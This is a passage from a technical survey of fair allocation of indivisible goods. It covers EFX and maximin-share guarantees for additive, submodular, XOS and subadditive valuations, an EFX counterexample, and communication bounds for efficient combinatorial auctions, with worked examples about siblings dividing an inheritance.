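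Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris (2026), in *Approximate-EFX Allocations with Ordinal and Limited Cardinal Information*, show that the best EFX guarantee from rankings alone is 1/(m − n), which for the ten siblings would be 1/1,390. A rule that achieves it lets all agents but one pick a single good each and gives the last agent everything else. Removing any one good from the last agent's bundle leaves m − n goods. Each of the other agents likes her own pick at least as much as any of these, so she values it at no less than 1/(m − n) of what remains.

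An algorithm that knows each agent's ranking of the goods can guarantee much more if it also asks for a few values. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues first ask each agent for the values of her top n − 1 goods. They then run O(log m) binary searches down her ranking to find where her values drop below certain thresholds, and treat all goods between two thresholds as equally valuable. Any good EFX algorithm can then use these rounded values. This guarantees a constant fraction of EFX from O(n + log² m) numbers per agent. For the ten siblings, that is about 120 numbers each, ignoring the constant, instead of 1,400. They also prove that guaranteeing a constant fraction requires a number of answers that grows at least about as fast as log m / log log m.

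When the number of agents is fixed, an algorithm that asks each agent for k numbers can achieve about m^(−1/(2k−1))/√k of EFX. For 1,400 goods, again ignoring constants, this is 1/1,400 with one number, about 1/16 with two and about 1/7 with three. If each agent assigns only two different values to the goods, O(log n) numbers per agent are enough for a constant fraction of EFX, regardless of m.

All of these results are for additive agents. The extra numbers can't solve the problem in the refrigerator example, because they are still values of single goods.

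### Learning from rejected allocations

In some settings nobody answers questions in advance. *Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback* (Liu, Kempe and Micha, 2026) gives the example of research groups that share a laboratory. Each group has its own complicated preferences over sets of time slots and would struggle to write them all down. A scheduler could instead announce an allocation for the week, wait for a complaint, and adjust. In the paper's model, each proposal that is not EF1 draws one complaint, of the form "group i envies group j even after the removal of any one slot". If several pairs have such envy, an adversary picks the one that the scheduler hears about.

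Liu and colleagues show that responding to such complaints by moving a slot from j to i can lead to a cycle, even with additive valuations. Their algorithm instead keeps track of all the additive valuations that fit the complaints so far. It takes a central one as a guess for each group and proposes an allocation that would be EF1 if the guesses were right. A complaint from group i means that the guess for i was wrong, and gives inequalities that rule out a sizeable part of the remaining valuations. This is the ellipsoid method from linear programming, and it reaches an EF1 allocation after a number of proposals polynomial in n and m.

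For general valuations, the same approach would have to track an unknown value for every bundle. Liu and colleagues avoid this by restricting the proposals. They put the goods in a row and give each agent one unbroken stretch plus at most one extra good, after proving that some EF1 allocation always has this form. Igarashi had shown in 2023 that the extra good isn't necessary. With 20 goods there are only 210 unbroken stretches, compared with 1,048,575 bundles, so the number of proposals is again polynomial. But the existence proof gives no fast way to find such an allocation, so the scheduler may need a very long time to compute each proposal.

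The number of proposals the scheduler needs depends heavily on what complaints reveal. If they reveal only that something is wrong, the number can grow exponentially with n, even when all agents have the same valuation and every good is worth 0 or 1. If they list every violation, the scheduler can imitate envy-cycle elimination and needs only polynomially many proposals and polynomial computing time for any monotone valuations.

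This kind of elicitation spares agents from judging hypothetical bundles, but they have to experience the unfair allocations. At one proposal a week, 100 rejected schedules would take almost two years. The process also ends when nobody complains, so if a group with reason to complain doesn't notice or speak up, the scheduler keeps an allocation that is not EF1. Liu and colleagues consider this acceptable because they view an allocation as fair enough when nobody is dissatisfied enough to object.

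## Existence theorems: the fairness each valuation class permits

Suppose the designer knows every agent's whole valuation and can examine every allocation. Envy-cycle elimination shows that at least one allocation is EF1, whatever class the valuations belong to. For MMS and EFX, the guarantee the designer can make weakens as the class widens.

### Two agents and four goods

A sister and brother inherit an oak chair, an oak desk, a walnut chair and a walnut desk. The sister wants furniture in one wood, so the two oak goods or the two walnut goods suit her. The brother wants two chairs for a dining room or two desks for an office. Each values a suitable pair at 4, and further goods add nothing. Each can split the four goods into two suitable pairs, so each has a maximin share of 4. But any pair that suits the sister leaves one chair and one desk for the brother, so at most one of them can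 get a suitable pair.

The damage depends on what an unsuitable pair is worth, and the valuation class limits how low that can be:

| Class | One good | Unsuitable pair | Suitable pair, or more goods | Fraction of the share that both can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submodular | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3/4 |
| XOS, hence subadditive | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
| General | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Diminishing returns keep the value of each unsuitable pair at 3 in the first row. For the sister, the oak chair forms an unsuitable pair with either walnut good. The three goods in these two pairs are worth 4 together, and the oak chair alone is worth 2, so by the submodular formula the values of the two pairs must add up to at least 6. An XOS valuation need not satisfy this inequality. The sister's XOS valuation has two lists, one with 2 on each oak good and one with 2 on each walnut good, so each unsuitable pair is worth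 only 2. In the last row the goods are complements, like a left and a right shoe, and one of the two people always ends up with nothing of value.

Cut and choose always gives two additive agents their full maximin shares. One agent divides the goods into two bundles so that the less valuable one is worth as much as possible to her, which guarantees her share whichever bundle she gets. The other takes the bundle he prefers, which is worth at least half of his total value, and his share is never more than that.

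Ghodsi and colleagues proved that 1/2 is the limit for XOS and subadditive agents. Two subadditive agents can always reach it by the same cut and choose, because the better side is still worth at least half of everything to the brother. Christodoulou and colleagues extend the idea to three agents:

1. Agent 1 splits the goods into three bundles that each meet her share. Agents 2 and 3 each split the goods into two bundles that meet theirs.
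2. Agent 2's split cuts each of agent 1's bundles into two parts, and by subadditivity one part is worth at least half the bundle. For at least two of the three bundles, the valuable part lies on the same side of the split. Agent 2 will take her goods from the other side.
3. Agent 3's split cuts that other side in two. Agent 2 takes the part she prefers, which is worth at least half her share.
4. One of agent 3's bundles is still intact, and so are two valuable parts for agent 1. Agent 1 divides the remaining goods into two bundles, each containing one of these parts, and agent 3 chooses. Both get at least half their shares.

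### Maximin shares by class

The best known results for any number of agents, as of late 2026, are these:

| Class | Every instance allows at least | Some instance allows no more than |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 7/9 (0.778) | 20/21 (0.952) |
| Submodular | 10/27 (0.370) | 2/3 (0.667) |
| XOS | 5/16 (0.313) | 1/2 |
| Subadditive | 1/(8(1 + log* n)) | 1/2 |
| General | 0 | 0 |

Huang and Zhou (2025), in *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations*, proved that when valuations are additive, some allocation always gives every agent at least 7/9 of their maximin share. They verified the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Over the preceding decade, the guarantee had risen from 2/3 to 3/4 and then to 3/4 + 3/3836, before Heidari, Kaviani and colleagues (2025) reached 10/13 in *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations*. Ezra and Garbuz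 (2026), in *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations*, used an instance with four agents and eleven goods to lower the upper limit on any such guarantee from 39/40 to 20/21.

*Cycle Cancellation for Submodular Fractional Allocations and Applications* (Chekuri, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) lists 10/27 as the best guarantee for submodular agents. Christodoulou and colleagues used a three-agent instance to lower the limit from 3/4, the value in the furniture example, to 2/3. The XOS and subadditive guarantees come from *Toward Constant-Factor Maximin Share Guarantees for Subadditive Valuations* (Li and Sun, 2026).

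Additive agents can be guaranteed much more because their values can be added up as goods are allocated. Heidari and colleagues describe the approach behind most additive proofs, and its simplest version guarantees each agent 1/2 of her share. It first scales the valuations so that every agent's share is 1. If some agent values a single good at 1/2 or more, she takes it and leaves. The other agents' shares don't fall, because each can drop the bundle containing that good from her partition and spread its other goods over the remaining bundles. Once no such good is left, goods go into a bag one at a time until some agent values the bag at 1/2 or more. She takes the bag and leaves, and the process repeats with a new bag.

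Each bag is worth less than 1 to every agent still waiting for one, because it was worth less than 1/2 to them before the last good was added, and that good was worth less than 1/2. The goods were worth at least 1 per agent when bag filling began, so enough remains for the others. This argument fails outside the additive class. If n agents each want only one of n identical refrigerators, worth 300 to each of them, then each agent's share is 300, but so is her value for all n refrigerators. Her total value doesn't determine how many shares are left.

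The additive bounds also depend on the number of agents. Three agents can always get 11/12 of their shares and four can get 4/5. In November 2026, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *(1-ε)-MMS Allocations*, and Feige and Grinberg (2026), in *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents*, independently proved that the best possible fraction approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. The first paper bounds the shortfall by a constant times (log log n / log n)^(1/8). Without the constant, this is about 0.83 for a million agents, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for ten agents. Ezra and Garbuz show that the shortfall can't vanish quickly. For large n, in some instances every allocation leaves an agent short by at least a constant times 1/(log n)² of her share.

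The number of goods at which exact MMS allocations can first fail to exist hardly depends on the valuation class. Ezra and Garbuz cite Feige's proof that, for large n, n agents always have an MMS allocation of at most n + c log n goods, for some constant c, even with general valuations. They also give additive instances with only n + O(log n) goods and no MMS allocation, and *On MMS allocations with few items* (2026) gives submodular ones with about n + log n goods. The class has much more effect on how far short of their MMS agents can fall.

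### Subadditive agents and the iterated logarithm

The iterated logarithm, log* n, is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm of n to get down to 1 or less. For 65,536 the successive logarithms are 16, 4, 2 and 1, so log* 65,536 is 4. For every n with fewer than 19,729 digits, log* n is at most 5.

Li and Sun's exact guarantee is 1/(4D − 2), where D is the smallest power of two that is at least 1 + log* n. This gives 1/14 for three to 16 agents and 1/30 for any larger number that could occur in practice. Whether a single constant works for every n is still open, but this matters little to a designer. A more immediate limitation is that the theorem improves on EF1 only for 15 or 16 agents, or for more than 30, because any EF1 allocation already gives subadditive agents at least 1/n of their shares.

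The proof first gives every agent a bundle worth at least half her share, while allowing the bundles to overlap. It does this in layers. In each layer, the remaining agents divide all the goods among themselves, and any agent whose bundle is worth at least half her share records it and leaves. The agents who are left then divide all the goods again in the next layer. A good can appear in only one recorded bundle per layer, so it appears in at most as many bundles as there are layers.

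Each waiting agent still has n separate bundles that meet her share, and fewer and fewer rivals for them. An earlier lemma by Seddighin and Seddighin leaves at most n/2 agents waiting after one layer, n/6 after two and n/42 after three. From then on, Li and Sun hold a kind of auction without payments:

1. Each of the u waiting agents gets a bidding budget of 1 and divides it equally among several trials.
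2. In each trial she picks one of her n bundles at random and places random bids on its goods.
3. Her bids from all trials add up, and the highest bidder on each good wins it.

Her rivals' bids total at most u − 1, and her n bundles don't overlap, so most of them attract little competition. When two people bid on the same bundle, every good goes to one or the other, so by subadditivity at least one of them wins goods worth at least half the bundle. A game-theoretic argument turns this into a random way of bidding that succeeds with probability at least 1/2 whenever rival bids on the bundle total at most half her own budget for the trial. She needs only one successful trial, and with about n/(4u) trials, the chance that all of them fail is at most (3/4)^(n/(4u)), which shrinks very fast as u falls.

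For a million agents, the bounds on the number still waiting after each layer are 500,000, 166,666, 23,809, 1,340 and 0. Five layers are therefore enough, so each good is in at most five recorded bundles.

A rounding theorem by Feige then makes the bundles disjoint. If no good is in more than D bundles, each agent can keep a part of her bundle B_i worth at least

v_i(B_i)/D − ((D − 1)/D) · (her value for the best single good in B_i).

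Agents who value a single good at the target fraction or more take it at the start, as in the additive argument, so the second term is small. With D = 8, a bundle worth 1/2 and goods worth less than 1/30, the formula gives at least 1/16 − (7/8)(1/30) = 1/30. Li and Sun developed these proofs in long conversations with AI models, mainly GPT 5.6 and GPT 6. The proofs show that a good allocation exists, but finding it may take exponential time even if the designer knows every valuation.

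### How much structure restores a constant

Bangachev and Weinberg introduced a hierarchy of valuation classes between XOS and subadditive, which Li and Sun use to find where constant guarantees begin. A valuation is q-partitioning if, whenever a bundle is divided into at most q groups, the groups can be given non-negative prices that meet two conditions. The prices must add up to the bundle's value, and the total price of any selection of groups must be no more than the value of those groups combined.

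The three-good valuations from the first table of classes illustrate the test. If one, two and three goods are worth 2, 3 and 5, a division into a single good and a pair passes with prices 2 and 3. A division into three single goods fails because its prices would form an XOS list totaling 5, and no such list exists for these values. The valuation is therefore 2-partitioning but not 3-partitioning. If the full set is worth 4.5 instead, the division into three single goods passes with a price of 1.5 on each. In general, the 2-partitioning valuations are exactly the subadditive ones, and the m-partitioning valuations are exactly the XOS ones.

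Prices matter because an agent who has a group of goods taken from her loses at most the group's price in value. If her bundle is divided into groups, the losses from taking each group separately therefore add up to at most the bundle's value. Suppose any one of three goods is worth 2, any two are worth 3 and all three are worth 5. Taking any one good from the full bundle loses her 2, and the three losses total 6, which is more than the bundle is worth, so no such prices exist.

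Li and Sun use this limit to repair an unfair allocation step by step. If an agent is below her target, they consider giving her each of the n bundles in her own maximin partition, taking the goods from whoever holds them. Because the bundles are disjoint, the other agents' total loss across all n options is limited. If the total gain exceeds the total loss, at least one transfer raises a measure of overall satisfaction. The procedure makes that transfer and repeats until nobody is below target. The basic version works only for very low targets. Li and Sun get constants by dividing the agents into groups or, when q is larger than n, by also considering parts of bundles.

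For ten agents, their guarantees are:

| Prices must exist for divisions into up to | Guaranteed fraction of the share |
|---|---|
| 5 groups | 1/17 |
| 8 groups | 4/35 (0.114) |
| 10 groups | 1/6 |
| 20 groups | 1/4 |
| any number of groups (XOS) | 5/16 |

The first of these is below the 1/10 that EF1 already provides. The designer therefore needs somewhat less than the full XOS condition. For ten siblings with 1,400 goods, prices for divisions into 20 groups give most of the XOS guarantee. This weaker condition makes a promise easier to justify, but it does not make the valuation easier to report, because the test still covers every bundle.

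### An instance with no EFX allocation

Until 2026, nobody knew whether EFX allocations always exist. In *EFX Need Not Exist*, Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026) showed that they don't for general and submodular valuations, using an instance with three agents and eight goods. They first found a counterexample with a SAT solver, a program that searches for a solution to a long list of logical conditions, and then worked with AI models to find a version that people can check by hand.

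The goods are two As, two Bs, two Cs, one x and one y. Agents a, b and c each have a special interest in the goods that carry their letter. Initially, a single good is worth 1, pairs have the values below, and a larger bundle is worth as much as its best pair.

| Pair | Agent a | Agent b | Agent c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ay | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| By | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Cy | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| BC | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| AC | 2 | 5 | 2 |
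| AB | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Ax | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Bx | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Cx | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| AA, BB, CC, xy | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With these values, only one allocation is EFX, apart from versions that swap the letters:

1. Everyone gets at least two goods. Otherwise someone has a value of at most 1, while another agent has four goods or more. Any four goods contain a pair worth more than 1 to each agent, and that pair is still there after the removal of some other good.
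2. Suppose agent a gets y. Her bundle can't have three or more goods. If it included a B, agent b would see By, worth 6 to him, and without y he can get at most 5. The same goes for a C and agent c. If it included only As and x besides y, the others would see Ay, worth 3 to each. To match that, each of them needs an A or the x, and at most one of those goods is left.
3. So agent a has y and one other good. With xy, worth 1, she would envy any bundle of three or more goods. With By, worth 3, no bundle of three or more may contain Ax or BC, so the others must split the rest as AAB and CCx, or as AACC and Bx. In either case the holder of x would envy the other bundle even without one of its goods. Cy fails in the same way, so she has Ay.
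4. Agents b and c divide A, B, B, C, C and x. A check of the possible splits shows that b must hold AC or Bx, and c must hold AB or Cx. There is only one A and one x, so one agent uses the A and the other uses the x. Say b has Bx and c has AB. Neither C can go to c, because b would then see AC, worth 5 to him, while his own bundle is worth 4.

This leaves Ay for a, BCCx for b and AB for c. Akrami and colleagues then change the valuations so that any bundle containing B, C and x is worth 7 to a, any containing A, C and x is worth 7 to b, and any containing A, B and x is worth 7 to c. Removing one C from b's bundle leaves BCx, which a values at 7. She values her own bundle at 6, so the allocation is no longer EFX.

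The change could have made some other allocation EFX by raising an agent's value for their own bundle. Suppose agent a holds BCx. Removing one good can leave Bx, worth 4 to b, or Cx, worth 4 to c. To match that, b needs By or AC, and c needs Cy or AB. If b took By, no B or y would be left for c, who could then have neither pair. So b has AC and, by the same reasoning, c has AB. Only y is left, and no agent can receive it. Added to a's or c's goods, it would form By, worth 6 to b, and added to b's goods, it would form Cy, worth 6 to c, while b and c each have 5. So in an EFX allocation nobody holds a bundle worth 7 to them. Everyone then values their own bundle the same as before the change and the other bundles at least as much, so the only candidate is the allocation that has just failed.

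If one C is left out, the agents can receive Ay, BCx and AB, which is an EFX allocation. Mahara proved that, for any valuations, leaving out at most n − 2 goods is enough to allocate the rest EFX. Akrami and colleagues prove that an EFX allocation always exists for three agents and at most seven goods, so eight is the smallest number of goods for which one can fail to exist. For every n ≥ 4 agents, they obtain counterexamples with n + 5 goods or more. For general valuations, only the case of n ≥ 4 agents and exactly n + 4 goods is open.

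The values above are not submodular, but EFX depends only on which of two bundles an agent prefers. Akrami and colleagues show that adding a tiny bonus for each good gives the agents rankings in which extra goods always help, without removing any envy, and that weighted-coverage valuations can reproduce any such ranking. These valuations measure a bundle by the people it reaches, as with advertising slots, and some people count for more than others. The construction compresses the top of the scale. With eight goods, each step up the ranking closes all but 1/256 of the remaining distance to the maximum, so later steps add almost nothing and returns diminish. *Counterexamples to EFX for Submodular and Subadditive Valuations* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) uses the same pair values with a few more exceptional triples and gives a short explicit formula, with eleven groups of people and a total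 value of 49.

### Approximate EFX

Whether an EFX allocation exists depends only on how agents rank bundles, but the amount of envy depends on the numerical values. For general valuations, the designer can't guarantee any positive fraction of EFX. Replacing each value k in the counterexample with L^k preserves every preference and makes every EFX violation at least a factor of L, and L can be arbitrarily large.

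Subadditivity limits how far apart the values can be. Akrami and colleagues replace the values 1 to 7 with seven numbers in geometric progression from 1/2 to 1. The valuation is subadditive because any two bundles have a combined value of at least 1, and no bundle is worth more than 1. Each value is 2^(−1/6), or about 0.891, times the next higher one, so no allocation is better than about 0.891-EFX. For submodular agents, Akrami and colleagues choose coverage weights that make the competing violations about equally bad, which gives a limit of about 0.957.

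| Class | Guaranteed fraction of EFX, any number of agents | Guaranteed for three agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.618 | 1 | none known below 1 |
| Submodular | 1/2 | 0.794 | 0.957 |
| Subadditive | 1/2 | 0.794 | 0.891 |
| General | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the 0.794 result, only one of the three agents gets less than exact EFX, and only that agent's valuation has to be subadditive. The other two can have any valuations. Chaudhury, Garg and Mehlhorn proved that three additive agents always have an EFX allocation. Whether this holds for four or more additive agents is open, except in special cases such as four agents with at most nine goods, or any number of agents with at most three different valuations among them.

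### Weaker promises and typical outcomes

The worst instance in a class determines its fairness guarantee. Moving from additive to subadditive valuations adds worse instances but doesn't change what is possible in the additive ones. Siblings with additive valuations can get 7/9 of their shares whether or not the designer knows that their valuations are additive, but a designer who knows only that the valuations are subadditive can't promise this in advance.

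Many of the bad instances have a few very valuable goods. If no good is worth more than 1% of an agent's maximin share, additive agents can all get 99% of their shares, because each loses at most one good's worth of value when a proportional division is rounded to whole goods. Chekuri and colleagues show that submodular agents can then get close to 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of their shares, compared with the 37% guaranteed in general. A large library is much closer to this case than an estate made up of a house and a car.

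The EFX failure can also be slight. In Mackenzie and Suzuki's valuations, the allocation Ay, BCCx, AB violates EFX only for agent a, who values her own goods at 47 and b's bundle, less one good, at 49. Manurangsi's theorem on shuffled goods also covers EFX, because envy-free allocations are EFX, but it applies only to enormous numbers of goods.

Asking for additive reports does not restore the additive guarantee when agents' valuations are not additive. Suppose the sister and brother with the oak and walnut furniture have the XOS valuations and each report 2 for every good. Under these reports, any two goods meet a share of 4. The procedure might give her the oak chair and walnut desk, and him the oak desk and walnut chair. Both would appear to have their full shares, but each would have goods they value at only 2. Another allocation would give one of them 4 and the other 2.

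## Communication theorems for efficient auctions

The sister and brother with the oak and walnut furniture can't both get a suitable pair, but one can pay the other to make up for it. In the XOS version, if the sister takes a suitable pair worth 4 to her, her brother is left with a pair worth 2 to him, and a payment of 1 from her gives each of them 3. When agents can compensate one another like this, a designer can look for an allocation with the highest welfare and use payments to share the gain. Such an allocation always exists, so the only difficulty is finding it.

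### Prices that every efficient protocol reveals

Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that any protocol that always finds an efficient allocation also reveals prices that support it. Prices support an allocation if each agent prefers her own bundle to any other at her prices and no other allocation would bring the seller more revenue. These prices can differ between agents, and a bundle's price need not be the sum of the prices of its goods.

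In Parkes's one-good auction, for example, the bidding ends at a price that the winner will pay and the others won't. The general proof follows the same idea:

1. When a protocol ends, its messages fit some set of possible valuations for each agent. Each agent speaks only from her own valuation, so any possible valuation of one agent can occur with any possible valuation of another. The chosen allocation must be the best one for every such combination.
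2. Set each agent's price for a bundle, relative to the one she received, at the most that any of her possible valuations would gain from the switch. At these prices she never wants to switch.
3. If another allocation brought in more revenue, some combination of possible valuations would have higher welfare there. Step 1 rules this out.

The proof assumes honest agents, so the prices are not there to motivate anyone. They are information that the task itself requires.

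The prices a protocol must reveal can be as detailed as a bidder's whole valuation. Suppose a woman values a pair of shoes at 10 and a single shoe at 0. Her brother, a painter, wants a shoe for a still life and values either shoe, or both, at 10. Every way of handing out the shoes has welfare 10. Suppose she gets both. Her brother's prices for one shoe and for the pair must each be at least 10, or he would want to buy. The seller must not prefer to sell him the pair, so the woman's price for the pair is at least 10, and it is at most 10 because she buys it. The seller must also not prefer to sell them one shoe each, so the woman's price for a single shoe is 0. Her prices therefore equal her values for every bundle.

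The same construction works for any valuation v. The other agent has the dual valuation, which values a bundle S at v(M) − v(M∖S). Every allocation then has welfare v(M), the prices are fully determined, and the protocol's messages reveal all of v. With 20 goods, v consists of 1,048,575 numbers, as many as in one agent's full report. That many numbers is also enough for two agents, because one can report its full valuation and the other can then pick the best allocation.

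The dual of a submodular valuation is submodular only if the valuation is additive, so Nisan and Segal use half-size bundles. With 20 goods, let agent 1 value bundles of up to nine goods at 2 per good, each bundle of ten at some number between 19 and 20, and larger bundles at 20. Let agent 2's valuation have the same form, but value each bundle of ten at 39 minus agent 1's value for the other ten goods. Every equal split then has welfare 39, and every other split has at most 38. All 184,756 equal splits are therefore optimal, and a protocol that guarantees the best welfare must communicate at least 184,755 numbers. Even guaranteeing more than 97.5% of the best welfare takes at least 184,755 bits.

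The best welfare is much harder to approximate with general valuations. Selling all m goods as one lot to the highest of n bidders guarantees 1/n of the best welfare, and Nisan and Segal prove that guaranteeing more requires a number of bits exponential in m/n². For three agents, their lower bound is about 340 million bits with 400 goods, but less than one bit with 20 goods, where it rules out nothing. They also construct probability distributions for which even the expected number of bits is exponential, but they don't claim that these distributions are realistic.

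### What polynomial communication can guarantee

Restricting the valuations helps, but how much varies widely by class. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) collects the known results for the first four classes in this table. The last row comes from Nisan and Segal.

| Class | Fraction of the best welfare that polynomial communication can guarantee | Limit on any such guarantee |
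|---|---|---|
| General | about 1/√m | about 1/√m |
| Subadditive | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| XOS | 1 − 1/e (0.632) | 1 − 1/e |
| Submodular | slightly above 1 − 1/e | 1 − 1/(2e) (0.816) |
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 |

These guarantees hold for any number of agents, and some of them improve when there are few. For n XOS agents the fraction is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which is 3/4 for two agents and about 0.70 for three. The guarantee for subadditive valuations does not improve, since Ezra, Feldman and colleagues showed that guaranteeing more than 1/2 takes exponential communication even for two agents.

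For general valuations over m goods, a greedy protocol guarantees at least 1/√m of the optimal welfare. Each agent names the bundle S with the highest ratio of value to √|S|, the agent with the highest ratio takes her bundle and leaves, and the rest repeat this with the remaining goods. Suppose one agent wants all 100 goods and values them at 10, and 100 others each want a different good at 1. All the ratios equal 1. If the protocol breaks the tie in favour of the first agent, the welfare is 10 and the optimum is 100, so the protocol achieves only the guaranteed tenth. With 100 goods and fewer than ten agents, selling everything as one lot has a better guarantee.

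A different greedy protocol guarantees half the best welfare for submodular agents. It takes the goods in a fixed order, asks every agent how much the next good would add to what she already has, and gives it to the highest bidder. This takes nm numbers, the same as additive reports. The protocol can lose almost half the best welfare. Suppose the heir needs one refrigerator and values either of two at 301, while her brother has room only for the smaller one, which he values at 300. If the smaller one comes first, the heir gets it. The larger one is then useless to both, and welfare is 301 instead of 601.

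### A linear program that agents solve by answering demand queries

The fractions for XOS and subadditive agents come from a calculation that pretends agents can hold fractions of bundles. Let x_{i,S} be the fraction of bundle S that agent i holds. The linear program is:

maximise the sum of x_{i,S} · v_i(S) over all agents i and bundles S,

where each agent's fractions add up to at most 1, and for each good, the fractions of all bundles that contain it add up to at most 1.

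For the furniture, the sister can hold a half share of the oak pair and a half share of the walnut pair, while her brother holds a half share of the two chairs and a half share of the two desks. Each good is split equally between them, and the total value is 4 + 4 = 8, although no allocation of whole goods exceeds 6.

With 20 goods the program has over a million unknowns for each agent. Its dual, a program with the same optimum, has only m + n unknowns, a price for each good and a surplus for each agent. It minimises their sum, on condition that no bundle gives an agent more than her listed surplus at those prices. Each agent has one condition per bundle, but a single demand query checks them all. The protocol quotes the prices and asks which bundle she would buy. If that bundle gives her more than her listed surplus, its condition is violated. Otherwise, all her conditions hold. The ellipsoid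 method, which the complaint-based scheduler also uses, then needs only polynomially many rounds.

Feige (2007), in *On Maximizing Welfare when Utility Functions are Subadditive*, uses lotteries to turn the fractions into a real allocation. Each agent first draws one bundle, with her fractions as the probabilities. If several agents have drawn the same good, another lottery decides who keeps it. In the furniture example, the sister's pair and the brother's pair always share exactly one good. The winner of the coin toss has a suitable pair worth 4, and the loser has one good worth 2. The total of 6 is 3/4 of the program's value, and no rounding method could do better here.

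The analysis for XOS agents uses the fact that an agent who keeps each good in a bundle with probability at least q keeps at least a fraction q of the bundle's value on average. This holds because an XOS agent's value for a bundle is a sum over a single list. This bound can fail for subadditive valuations. Suppose one, two and three goods are worth 2, 3 and 5. An agent who loses one of three goods at random keeps each with probability 2/3, but the remaining two are worth 3, which is less than two thirds of 5.

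So for XOS agents only the lottery's odds matter. With equal odds, an agent keeps a good she has drawn with probability at least 1/2, because she has at most one rival for it on average. But equal odds disadvantage agents with small shares. If agent 1 draws a good with probability 0.99 and agent 2 with probability 0.01, agent 2 almost always faces a rival and keeps the good only about half the time. Feige's rule for two agents gives each agent a chance equal to the other's share, so agent 2 wins a contested good with probability 0.99. Each agent then keeps a good she has drawn with probability 0.99, and this probability is at least 3/4 for any shares.

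If N agents each independently draw a good with probability 1/N, the chance that nobody draws it is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is below 1/e. Someone therefore gets the good with probability above 1 − 1/e, and by symmetry each agent gets it with probability above (1 − 1/e)/N. Since each agent draws it with probability 1/N, an agent who draws the good keeps it with probability above 1 − 1/e. Feige extends this to unequal shares by treating a large share as many small ones, each with the same chance of winning.

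Simple lotteries like these can lose far more than half of the value for subadditive agents, so Feige uses a more elaborate one to guarantee 1/2. None of his lotteries requires further queries to the agents, and each agent's expected value is at least the stated fraction of her value in the linear program. For submodular agents, *The Submodular Welfare Problem with Demand Queries* (Feige and Vondrák, 2010) improves on 1 − 1/e by a small constant.

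These results depend on demand queries. With polynomially many value queries, no procedure can guarantee XOS or subadditive agents more than about √(log m / m) of the optimal welfare, according to a table in *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees* (Qiu and Weinberg, 2024). For 100 goods, that is about a quarter, ignoring constants. But Feige points out that a demand query can be NP-hard to answer even for an agent whose submodular valuation has a short description, such as one who values a set of points in a network at the number of links that touch them.

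### Rising prices for gross substitutes

For gross substitutes valuations, one price per good is always enough to support a best allocation, and an auction with rising prices finds such prices:

1. All prices start at 0, and nobody holds anything.
2. The auctioneer asks an agent what she would buy if the goods she holds, and those nobody holds, cost their current price, while goods that others hold cost 10 more.
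3. She takes the goods she named. The price of each one that she took from someone else goes up by 10.
4. The auction ends when no agent wants to take anything more.

In the earlier example of the heir and her brother, she needs only one refrigerator, which she values at 300, and she values the piano at 500 and the desk at 250. He values each refrigerator at 250, the desk at 150 and the piano at 100. Their bidding raises the price of each refrigerator to about 250, the desk to about 150 and the piano to about 100. She gets one refrigerator, the piano and the desk, and he gets the other refrigerator. Welfare is 1,050 + 250 = 1,300, the highest possible.

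Step 3 depends on gross substitutes. When an agent loses a good to someone else, only that good's price rises, so she still wants the goods she has left. Once a good has a holder, it therefore always has one, and any good unsold at the end has a price of 0. The agent from the first section whose total value is capped at 4 violates gross substitutes, because she drops good 2 when the price of good 1 rises. Good 2 can then be left unsold at a positive price.

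To halve the pricing error, the auctioneer has to halve the increment, which roughly doubles the number of rounds. Nisan and Segal show that for gross substitutes, the linear program has an optimal solution in whole numbers, and the number of demand queries needed to solve it grows only with the number of digits of precision.

The length of a report therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to find an efficient allocation. With 40 goods, some gross substitutes valuations take billions of bits to report, as the matroid count showed. But 40 prices are enough to support the best allocation, and the agents can find them with polynomial communication. The submodular agent in the half-size example needs 184,756 numbers to report her valuation of 20 goods, which is fewer bits than some gross substitutes agents need for 40. Yet no protocol with polynomial communication always finds the best allocation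 among such agents.

### Agents who want one fixed bundle

The link also fails in the other direction. A single-minded agent wants one particular bundle and has no use for anything that doesn't contain all of it. Her report is as short as reports get: the bundle and a number. If every agent were single-minded, they could simply report everything. Qiu and colleagues show that when single-minded agents join an auction with richer valuations, the fraction of the best welfare that polynomial communication can guarantee falls:

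| Other agents | Without single-minded agents | With single-minded agents |
|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| XOS | 1 − 1/e (0.632) | 1/2 |

Their small illustration has 24 goods in a grid of four rows and six columns. Each of four XOS agents cares about a different row and has a list of pairs of columns that suit her. Each of six single-minded agents wants a different whole column. A suitable pair is worth 1.5 to an XOS agent and a column is worth 1 to its single-minded agent, so either group could get 6 if it had the grid to itself. If columns 5 and 6 are a pair on all four lists, the XOS agents can share those two columns and still get 6, while four single-minded agents get the other columns, for a total welfare of 10.

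To reach it, the agents have to find a pair that is on all four lists. This is easy with six columns. In a grid with very many columns, where each agent has exponentially many small suitable sets, polynomial communication can't find the common set. If a protocol satisfies the XOS agents without finding it, they use up goods in nearly every column, which leaves nearly all the single-minded agents unsatisfied. The protocol can therefore satisfy only one of the two groups, and gets about half of the best welfare.

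No two XOS agents in this example want the same good, so without the single-minded agents, each could take her row, and one message from each would be enough. The problem is hard because each single-minded agent wants goods from several rows. In the proof for subadditive agents, it is also hard to divide the goods well within each column.

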